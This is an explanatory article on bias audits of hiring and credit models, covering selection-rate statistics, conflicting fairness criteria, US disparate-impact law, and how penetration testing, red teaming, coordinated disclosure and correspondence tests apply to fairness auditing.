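# Security-style red teaming and outside review in bias audits of deployed AI systems

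## What a bias audit measures

A bias audit, also called a fairness audit, is a structured test of whether a system treats groups of people differently in ways that a stated standard forbids. Most audited systems are statistical models that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The groups are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The usual measures come from US employment law of the 1970s. Researchers and some companies have since tried to adopt practices from computer security, where outsiders attack a system, report the flaws they find and publish them.

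How well security methods work in a bias audit depends partly on what the auditor is looking for. Bias is less definite than a break-in, which either succeeds or fails. Bias usually shows up as a difference between rates over many decisions, and somebody has to choose which rates to compare and how large a difference counts.

### From application to decision

The hiring vendor pymetrics is a well-documented example of a provider, the company that builds or runs the audited system. Applicants to its client companies played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. To build a model for a given job, pymetrics trained a classifier using the game records of at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The classifier gave each new applicant a score between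 0 and 1 based on their play. Pymetrics labeled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those who scored below it "do not recommend".

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, 41.8% of them ended in "do not recommend". The researchers count that as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than any hiring manager reads. Some clients saw three colours or five tiers instead of two labels. Credit models work in much the same way. A model estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender sets a cut-off.

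The games contained no overt demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Bommasani and colleagues still found racial disparities, which were large for some jobs. This can happen if the 50 employees used as examples come mostly from one group, because any habit of play more common in that group will then raise scores, whether or not it relates to the work.

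Other inputs can also act as proxies for the missing trait. A postcode is a familiar example. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, describe a subtler kind, triangulation, in which a flexible model combines several innocent-looking inputs and the combination reveals the borrower's group. They also tested models on a database of retail borrowers, with and without gender as an input. With gender included, their tests rejected the hypothesis that the models were fair. With gender removed, most models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed, and the results varied considerably with the settings a developer chooses before training.

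### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures need only two facts about each applicant: the group and the decision. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome,

$$s_g = \frac{\text{applicants in group } g \text{ with the favourable outcome}}{\text{all applicants in group } g}$$

An auditor can then compare two groups by division or by subtraction. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio; subtracting one rate from the other gives the demographic parity gap:

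$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}} \qquad\qquad d_g = s_{\max} - s_g$$

The gap between two groups' approval rates and the ratio of those rates can give different impressions of how serious a disparity is. Approval rates of 95% and 80% have a gap of 15 points and a ratio of 0.84. Rates of 20% and 5% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.25. The first disparity looks mild as a ratio of approval rates, but the second group's applicants are rejected four times as often (20% against 5%).

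US practice is based on the ratio of groups' selection rates. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which is a large and statistically significant disparity in outcomes, whatever the employer intended. A smaller disparity may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants atypical.

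To deal with small numbers, auditors use the two-sample z-test. It compares the gap with the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups really faced the same selection rate:

$$z = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \qquad \hat p = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for the two groups combined. Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, record adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Chance alone produces a z that large about one time in twenty.

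Suppose an employer's model selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The pooled rate is 0.525, the denominator of the z statistic is about 0.071, and z is 0.15/0.071, or about 2.1. Both tests indicate adverse impact. Now suppose a smaller employer uses the same model and selects 24 of 40 men and 18 of 40 women. The rates and the ratio are the same, but the denominator rises to about 0.112 and z falls to about 1.3, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. At these rates, z reaches 1.96 with about 86 people in each group. The model is just as biased at the smaller employer, but the auditor has too few cases to show it. The guidelines partly address this by letting enforcers consider a longer period, or the results when others used the same procedure in similar circumstances.

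Very large samples have the reverse problem, because a difference can be statistically significant and still pass the ratio test. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Roughly 480,000 White and 120,000 Black applicants reported their race, which puts z above 30, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Yet the ratio is 0.90, so the pooled figures pass. The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues measured each position separately, as the guidelines specify.

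An audit's result can depend on how the auditor handles missing data and which stages of hiring the audit covers. Nearly 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no race on record. An auditor has to leave such people out or guess their race, and Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools forbid guessing. A screening model is one stage of hiring, followed by interviews and offers. Under the guidelines, enforcers look first at the whole process for a job, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the stages inside it. A model that screens out one group can therefore escape notice if later stages offset the disparity.

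### Error rates, calibration and why the standards conflict

Selection rates don't reflect whether an applicant would have done the job well or repaid the loan, though other measures do. Hurlin and colleagues count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine-learning literature, with no consensus on which to prefer. One modest refinement, conditional statistical parity, compares selection rates only among people in the same risk class, such as borrowers with similar income and credit history.

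Equal error rates (researchers also say "separation") means that people who in fact qualify have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and that people who do not qualify have the same chance of slipping through:

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified}, g) \ \text{and}\ P(\text{selected} \mid \text{unqualified}, g)\ \text{are the same for every } g$$

Calibration applies to the score rather than the decision based on it. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 turn out to qualify. Sufficiency, a closely related idea, means that once the score is known, knowing the person's group adds nothing to the prediction.

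In general, no model can satisfy all of these fairness criteria. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 in group B. A perfect predictor selects exactly those 70 people. It makes no errors, so its error rates are equal across groups, and its scores are calibrated if it gives 1 to everyone who is qualified and 0 to everyone else. But its impact ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. To reach 0.8, the employer must either select 20 unqualified people from group B, a quarter of the unqualified people in that group, while selecting none from group A, or reject 25 of the 50 qualified people in group A.

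Real predictors make mistakes, so they can also be calibrated without having equal error rates. Suppose a cruder model gives everyone in the same two groups a score of either 0.6 or 0.1, with the cut-off at 0.5.

| | Score 0.6 (selected) | Score 0.1 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (50 of 100 qualify) | 80 people, 48 qualify | 20 people, 2 qualify |
| Group B (20 of 100 qualify) | 20 people, 12 qualify | 80 people, 8 qualify |

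The scores are calibrated because in both groups 60% of the people scored 0.6 qualify, as do 10% of those scored 0.1. But the model rejects 2 of the 50 qualified people in group A (4%) and 8 of the 20 in group B (40%). It also selects 64% of the unqualified people in group A and 10% of those in group B. A provider could therefore truthfully report that the scores mean the same thing for both groups, while a critic could truthfully report that qualified people in group B are ten times as likely to be rejected as those in group A. Hurlin and colleagues credit two 2017 papers, one by Kleinberg and co-authors and one by Chouldechova, with proving mathematically that some of the definitions are incompatible.

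An auditor therefore has to name the standard before testing. The choice is partly moral, and it also depends on how far one trusts the figures of 50 and 20, because the record of who "qualified" may reflect earlier discrimination. Measuring error rates and calibration also requires the true outcomes, but a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, a problem known as selective labels. Likewise, an employer never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Outside auditors often lack even the outcomes that the company does have. Selection rates can be calculated without outcomes, which is probably one reason most audits rely on them.

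### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two theories of discrimination, which correspond only loosely to these measures. The summary attached to the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci et al. v. DeStefano et al* describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. Disparate impact covers policies that are not meant to discriminate but disproportionately harm minorities. An employer that feeds race into its model, or sets a separate cut-off for each race, risks a disparate treatment claim. If its model scores everyone by the same games but still recommends far fewer Black applicants, it risks a disparate impact claim.

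The second theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a passing mark on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even though the employer had no discriminatory intent, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

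The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the current three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. For models, this last step has become a search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business purpose about as well with smaller disparities. An impact ratio of 0.75 is evidence of a disparity, which is relevant only to the first step, and does not by itself establish that anyone broke the law.

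The two theories can also conflict. In *Ricci*, white firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam, and New Haven threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that discarding the results violated Title VII. Lowering the cut-off for group B in the example above would fix the impact ratio but invite the same objection. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, relied on this conflict in June 2026 when it called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. However, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out the following month that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII itself remained in force.

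### Who does the audit, and what they can reach

An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. An external auditor is a firm or researcher that the organisation hires, normally under a contract that fixes the scope. An uninvited outsider, such as a journalist, an academic or a non-profit, has no contract and may never tell the company about the test. The phrase "third-party audit" is used in different ways. Broadly, it means any audit by someone who neither builds, sells nor uses the system, so a hired firm can qualify. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors the audited organisation has not hired, and they include regulators.

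Researchers have studied pymetrics in several of these ways. The company's own staff published selection rates and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Academics funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The study by Bommasani and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because pymetrics gave them the data but gave up any right to edit or veto the results. None of these studies was plainly uninvited, as correspondence tests are. In those tests, researchers send employers applications that are alike in everything except a signal of group membership, such as a name. In the largest one that Bommasani and colleagues draw on, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms.

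Auditors also differ in how much of the system they can reach. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's parameters to crash-testing it and also examining every component. How much access an audit needs is disputed. Some auditors have no access to the model, only records of past decisions. They can compute every selection rate and impact ratio described above, but they cannot test how the model would have treated people who did not apply.

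## What penetration testing and cryptographic review would mean for bias

Computer security has long relied on two forms of outside review: companies hire testers to break into their systems, and cryptographers publish their designs so that anyone can attack them. Proposals to bring these practices to AI date back to at least 2020, when a large group of researchers recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises, try paying outsiders who report bias, and share records of incidents. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, adapted the security industry's whole development cycle, replacing break-ins with harm to people as the thing to prevent. A year later, Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* explained how to audit a system without its developer's cooperation. Critics have since asked how well these security methods suit AI.

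### How a penetration test proceeds

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, describes the usual procedure. During planning, before any testing begins, testers and managers agree on goals and rules, and management records its approval in writing. Without that approval, much of what the testers do next could be a crime.

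The testers also need a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get in. NIST distinguishes an outsider who knows little beyond the organisation's network addresses from an insider with an ordinary employee's access.

The testers then scan the network, compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses, and try to exploit the likely ones. A scan can only show that a weakness may exist, whereas a successful attack proves it. A successful attack often gives the testers access to further systems, so they scan again from there. At the end they write a report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix. The owner makes the fixes, and a second test can confirm that they worked. Penetration testing is expensive and can disable live systems, so NIST suggests that once a year may be enough.

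### Red teams and coordinated disclosure

Red teaming is looser than penetration testing. Its practitioners act as adversaries and look for failures that the builders did not foresee. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. For example, a penetration tester might report that the payroll server accepts an old password, while a red team might try to add its own members to the payroll and see whether the accounts staff notice.

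*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to the Prussian army's 1812 war game, *Kriegsspiel*, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teaming to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies still use the name but have lost much of the original idea. They want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field to help red teams question a plan before anyone builds it, whereas most AI red teams look for bad outputs from a finished model.

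Coordinated disclosure begins when somebody, often a person the vendor never hired, finds a flaw. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that vendors are not the only ones who discover weaknesses in their products. The finder tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair, commonly 90 days. According to CERT/CC, the goal is a patch, which the vendor usually releases with a public advisory. The finder waits because a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage. CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a way to reduce that advantage while the flaw remains open.

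### The same steps for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a provider sells a tool that scores CVs, and employers use it for 300 similar vacancies a year. Each vacancy draws 200 men and 200 women, and the tool forwards the 100 highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter. Typically, 60 of them are men and 40 are women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, the impact ratio is 0.67, and z is about 2.3 even for a single vacancy.

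A scope agreement for the audit would name the groups, the measure, the threshold and the period. It would also state whether auditors may send invented CVs to live vacancies, since those CVs could push real applicants off the list. Galinkin insists on testing the full system as deployed, because steps before and after the model can correct a bias or increase it. Here that means the software that extracts text from each CV, any automatic filters, the scoring model and the cut-off. For uninvited auditors, who have no scope agreement, Eticas Foundation calls for a feasibility assessment of whether they can lawfully obtain enough information.

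Threat modelling changes the most. Galinkin calls it harm modelling, since a tool can treat people unfairly without anyone attacking it. For example, the provider may have trained the model on past hires who were mostly men, or the text extractor may garble foreign qualifications. The auditors also list who the tool might harm. When Eticas Foundation audited facial recognition in insurance, it found that earlier research had shown bias against women and people of colour, but that nobody had tested how well it worked on people with visible disabilities.

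The threat model for a bias audit should also include the provider. A company that orders a penetration test normally wants to find its vulnerabilities, but a provider facing a bias audit may gain more from passing than from learning whether its system is biased. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) treats an audit as a contest with a "fairness-aware adversary", meaning an opponent that takes the fairness test into account.

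In the probing stage, auditors submit CVs and look for jobs or groups in which the scores fall. Suppose they compare 40 combinations of job and group, and count any difference large enough to arise by chance only one time in twenty. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%, even for a perfectly fair tool. Penetration testers rarely have this problem, because a break-in doesn't happen by chance, but bias auditors need a second round. In it, they pick the worst-looking comparisons, write down what they expect, and test again on new CVs.

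Security also has a numerical scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Bias has no agreed equivalent, though a rating would have to reflect how many people lose out and how much they lose. With equal selection rates, the tool would forward 50 women for each vacancy, ten more than it does now. That difference adds up to 3,000 places a year.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) suggests reporting a flaw on a form with sample inputs, the resulting outputs, and an explanation of how these contradict the system's declared purpose. The provider then looks for the cause and may retrain the model, drop an input or withdraw the tool. Galinkin advises planning in advance for how users would manage without the tool. The retest needs new CVs and has to cover every group, since a fix for one can hurt another. Cattell and colleagues would also keep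 the evidence and retest with it periodically, because an old flaw can return in a later version.

### What cryptographers publish and what they keep secret

Cryptographic review exposes a design to far more people than a penetration test does. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. A key is short, and its owner can replace it after a leak, but the design is in every device that uses the cipher, so many people can learn it and replacing it takes years.

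The US now chooses its encryption standards through public competitions. NIST asked for a new cipher in 1997 and accepted 15 candidates the following year. Anyone could examine the designs, including rival teams. Cryptographers found an attack on one, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, during the conference where its designers presented it. The winner, a Belgian design called Rijndael, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

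In 2016 NIST opened a similar process for methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and it published the first three standards in 2024. Researchers broke two prominent candidates in 2022. Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key of Rainbow, a finalist among the signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, less than a month after NIST had advanced it to another round.

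SIKE had been open to public attack for nearly five years when it was broken, so surviving review does not prove a design sound. Public review does leave a record of failed attacks by experts whose reputations would have gained from success, which a secret design lacks. The GSM phone network's A5/1 cipher was secret until researchers reconstructed it from a handset in 1999, and practical attacks followed within about a year.

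Applying Kerckhoffs's principle strictly to hiring would mean publishing the model. Providers would object that the model is their product, and applicants could use it to tailor their CVs. Zero-knowledge proofs may make publication unnecessary, because they can show that a secret model passes a test. A weaker version applies the principle to the audit instead. The auditor publishes the method, the metric and the threshold, and keeps only the test sample secret, drawing a fresh set of CVs each time. The sample serves as the key, because the auditor can replace it if it leaks.

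Publishing the method lets people object before anyone relies on the result. A statistician might notice that the auditor plans to pool all vacancies, which can hide disparities in individual jobs. The sample has to stay secret because a provider that knew the 1,000 test CVs could adjust its model to remove the disparity among those CVs alone. If the provider knows only how the auditor will draw the sample, the surest way to pass is to reduce the disparity among applicants generally.

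Passing an audit that uses test CVs is reliable evidence that a hiring tool is fair only if the provider cannot recognise the CVs and cannot keep retrying. Suppose an unfair tool has a 5% chance of passing any one audit by luck. If a provider submits 20 slightly different versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many the provider used.

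Cryptographers also have a clear claim to attack. The designers of a cipher maintain that nobody can recover the key with realistic effort, and one successful attack refutes that claim. A vendor's claim that "our tool is fair" is too vague to refute. Cattell and colleagues want vendors to declare what a system is for, with measures as precise as possible. One of their examples is an image generator whose makers promise that it will depict professionals at the demographic rates of the United States. The CV provider could promise that the impact ratio for women will be at least 0.8 in every job category over a year, which outsiders could then test.

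### The argument for borrowing, premise by premise

The case for treating bias like a security flaw depends on five claims.

1. The people who build a system miss some of its defects.
2. Outsiders with a motive will find them.
3. Anyone can check a reported defect cheaply.
4. The owner can fix it without doing harm elsewhere.
5. Publishing the finding helps everyone.

There is good evidence that insiders miss bias. Staff at pymetrics missed racial disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later found. Finding them required the company's data and a different way of counting, but no adversarial skill. In *Technology Ethics*, a 2022 essay comparing the two fields, Kherraz recalls that in its first weeks Google Photos labelled people with dark skin as gorillas. Outsiders also miss bias. Cattell and colleagues describe a model that an independent auditor certifies as unbiased and that later turns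 out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined.

It is less certain whether enough outsiders will come forward. Kherraz attributes the growth of hacking to curiosity, the respect of peers and the pleasure of beating a large company, and notes that hackers could start without anyone's permission. People who test for bias need access to the system, and many feel powerless once they find a problem, because the remedy is unclear and the company may not want to pay for it. In 2018, researchers at MIT launched TuringBox, a platform where some users would submit algorithms and others would examine them. It no longer exists, and Kherraz suspects that it failed to attract either group. Cash bounties are one attempt to give outsiders a reason to test for bias.

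Rejected applicants have the strongest motive to look for bias, but each of them sees only one decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling such experiences, because a single report can reveal a harm but nobody can act on it until someone combines it with others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) offers a method for doing this. On vaccine incident reports and mortgage decisions, the method correctly identified the groups that suffered disproportionate harm, using comparatively few reports. It would probably be harder to apply to hiring, because a patient usually notices a bad reaction, while an applicant who hears nothing may not know that software read the CV, let alone that it made a mistake.

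Checking a finding can be cheap or very expensive. An engineer can often confirm a software exploit by running it once. To confirm a difference between two selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is the same significance threshold as before, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 40%, n is about 390. For rates of 5% and 4%, which have the same impact ratio of 0.8, it is about 6,700. If the provider allowed it, a program could overnight submit 13,400 invented CVs, enough for both groups, while an outsider who has to wait for real applicants might need years. Some findings are closer to an exploit because they are easy to reproduce. If the tool scores a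 CV differently when only the applicant's name changes, anyone with access can repeat the comparison.

Even with enough data, the two sides may disagree about what it means. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of bias may rest on a skewed sample, and that a vendor may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify. Many providers also update their models without telling users, so a finding may no longer be reproducible. The parties can also accept every figure and still dispute whether there is a flaw, unless they set the standard before testing began. Security testers seldom need to do this.

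Repair is the weakest part of the analogy, because fixing a disparity by sex can create one by age. The CV tool always forwards 100 people, so each additional woman displaces a man. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, it has to forward 45 women and 55 men. Suppose half the applicants are over 40, and before the repair the tool forwarded 55 younger people and 45 older ones, a ratio of 0.82. If four of the five added women are under 40 and three of the five displaced men are over 40, the tool now forwards 57 younger people and 43 older ones, and the ratio falls to 0.75.

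Software patches sometimes break things too, but fixing one vulnerability does not usually require creating another. How much the difference matters depends partly on whether the original ranking was justified. If it was not, the displaced men have lost places they were not entitled to. The provider may also find a less discriminatory alternative, though a lower cut-off for women would expose the provider to a disparate treatment claim.

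The case for delaying publication is also weaker for bias. Kherraz observes that a security flaw tends to do no harm until someone exploits it, while a biased algorithm does harm for as long as it runs. A 90-day wait makes sense when publication would help attackers. In the CV example there are no attackers, and women would lose about 740 more places during the wait. The provider still deserves a chance to correct errors in the report, but that might take only a few weeks.

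Publishing a flaw may also help other companies less in bias auditing than in software security. Thousands of products can share one faulty software component, so a single notice protects many users, whereas a hiring model trained for one client may have flaws of its own. The channels for sharing flaws are also poor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" its software counterpart. Their survey did not include hiring or credit vendors.

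### Objections to the borrowed practices

A company can announce that experts attacked its tool without saying how long they had or what it did about their findings. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the problems and verifies the fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers outside assessment of the leading AI developers, says that red teaming depends on skill and is often not rigorous. It also notes that the worst failure testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

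A clean result from a red team is hard to interpret. Suppose testers look for CVs whose outcome changes when they swap the applicant's name. If they draw 300 CVs at random and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of CVs behave this way. They can't draw that conclusion from 300 CVs chosen by hand. A sensible audit would use both methods, the red team to suggest where to look and a random sample to estimate how common the problem is. Publishing the scope, the hours spent and the list of repairs would make a token exercise easier to spot.

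Providers can also tune their models to a published metric, and fresh samples do not prevent that. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns, drawing on financial audits, that criteria can turn into "gameable box-ticking". The CV provider could reach the threshold by forwarding a few extra women at random, which would do little for the qualified women it had ranked too low. Hiding the metric would be worse, because honest providers would not know what to aim for and nobody could challenge an auditor who had picked a lenient measure. Auditors can expose the random additions by also publishing a measure of accuracy, since the additions tend to lower the share of selected women who are qualified.

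Galinkin admits that he makes strong assumptions, namely that people can identify a harm and resolve it with sufficient care, that organisations want to do so, and that they have the skills. He acknowledges that most organisations lack the skills, citing a survey in which only 3 of 28 had assessed the security of their machine-learning systems. An adversarial audit of the kind Eticas Foundation describes does not depend on the provider's goodwill, but its evidence is weaker because the auditors can study only what they can observe from outside. The foundation does not present such audits as conclusive, but hopes they will prompt developers to act and help regulators ask the right questions. Majumdar and colleagues, who want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, concede that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend heavily on social context.

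Looking for flaws in a tool can also distract auditors from asking whether anyone should use it. Galinkin recommends always comparing an AI system with the option of not having one, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that red teams raise the question before design begins. An auditor of the CV tool could also address this question if the audit's scope allowed them to compare the tool with recruiters reading CVs themselves and to recommend withdrawing the tool.

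Someone also has to settle the dispute when a provider rejects a finding. In software security, a dispute can go to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a skewed selection rate does not qualify. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel that would hear both sides, examine the provider's confidential data if necessary, and rule on whether the system had departed from its declared purpose and limits. A provider could protect itself by declaring very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by counting any widespread use of a general-purpose model as within its declared scope, even if the provider never mentioned it. A hiring tool's use is already obvious, but the panel would still need a minimum standard of fairness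 that the provider does not set.

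## How outside testers search for unfair treatment

Outside testers cannot try every possible applicant, so they need a way to choose what to submit. The oldest method is the correspondence test, which social scientists have used for at least fifty years to study discrimination in hiring and housing. Newer methods search automatically for badly treated subgroups or use each answer to choose the next query. Researchers have also asked ordinary people which disparities deserve attention.

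### Correspondence tests

If, among real applicants, a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, the tool may be biased, or the women who applied may have been less qualified. In a correspondence test, the applicants differ only in the signal of group membership, so any difference in outcomes must come from that signal.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, for a total of 6,408 applications. They changed the name, title and pronouns to fit the assigned group. They also removed mentions of a husband or wife and replaced the applicant's college with one picked at random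 from three similar universities, because a college can hint at race.

Next they checked that the language models under test picked up the signal by asking them to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. They then asked for hiring scores and compared the averages. Because the eight versions of one application are not independent, the testers analyzed them as a cluster. The scores differed moderately by race and sex.

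Human employers would notice eight copies of the same CV, so researchers who test them write different CVs and assign the names at random, which makes the groups equally qualified on average. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the study behind the 83,000 applications mentioned earlier, Kline, Rose and Walters sent four pairs of applications to each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) used a looser design, in which research assistants sent four randomly generated CVs to each of 9,220 postings, and some postings received no Black-sounding name.

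How many applications a test needs depends mainly on the size of the gap it has to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a rule simple enough to memorise, which approximates the longer formula in the previous section:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applications in each group, $p$ is the average selection rate and $d$ is the gap. The rule assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the gap quadruples the number of applications needed. With $p = 0.5$, a five-point gap requires $16 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2 = 1{,}600$ applications per group, and a two-point gap requires 10,000.

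Employers contacted 24% of the applicants in the test by Kline and colleagues, and Black names lowered the rate by 2.1 percentage points. By Lehr's rule, about 6,600 applications per group would have been enough to detect that average gap. The researchers sent far more because they wanted to know which firms discriminated. They applied for at most 125 jobs at each firm, which gave them about 500 applications per race at each one. By the same rule, a sample of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 7.6 points or more.

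Software is easier to test, partly because a tester can submit two applications that really are identical except for the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 language models. Pairs in which a model accepts or rejects both applications don't show which group it favours, so the test counts only the pairs with different decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, made different decisions on 1,396 pairs. It chose the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Under Lehr's version of his rule for paired designs, detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,150 pairs when decisions differ as rarely as GPT-3.5-turbo's did, compared with 10,000 applications per group in the unpaired example.

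### What a changed name does not reveal

A correspondence test is good at finding disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact entirely. Suppose a CV tool deducts points for career breaks, and more women than men have taken one. Changing the name on a CV doesn't affect its score, so the tool passes the test, yet it still selects fewer women.

Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from their applications and found that the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained, perhaps from earlier jobs or from the way people spoke in interviews. A provider could therefore remove names and pass every name-swapping test while its disparities stayed much the same.

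Some systems take no input, such as a name, that a tester could swap to indicate a different group. The pymetrics games recorded how people played, with no name attached. To build a matched pair, a tester would have to know which habits of play are more common in one group, which is what the audit is meant to discover. A credit model that uses only income, debts and payment history poses the same difficulty. For these systems, an auditor needs records of real people, or realistic profiles, from each group.

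Names are also imprecise signals. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cautions that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". A name may suggest class, age or religion as well as race. Using many names helps (Gaebler and colleagues used twenty for each group), unless most of them share the same second association.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

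Correspondence tests usually compare groups that the tester chose in advance, but a model can treat each of those groups equally and still mistreat a combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a model selects every Black man, every White woman and nobody else. The model selects half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes separate audits by race and by sex even though it selects no Black women.

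The number of trait combinations to check grows quickly. With two sexes, six races, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability, there are 314 subgroups, counting those defined by only some of the traits, such as "women over 60". Each additional yes-or-no trait roughly triples the number. Auditors may also want to check groups that aren't simple combinations of traits, such as everyone whose weighted total of several traits passes a threshold.

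Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to finding a simple rule that uses only protected traits to predict the model's decisions better than chance. The people such a rule picks out are a subgroup that the model treats differently. When the auditor can't assume that any rule fits well, this machine learning problem is called agnostic learning, and it is computationally hard in the worst case even for very simple rules. An auditor who finds no unfair subgroup therefore usually cannot be sure that none exists.

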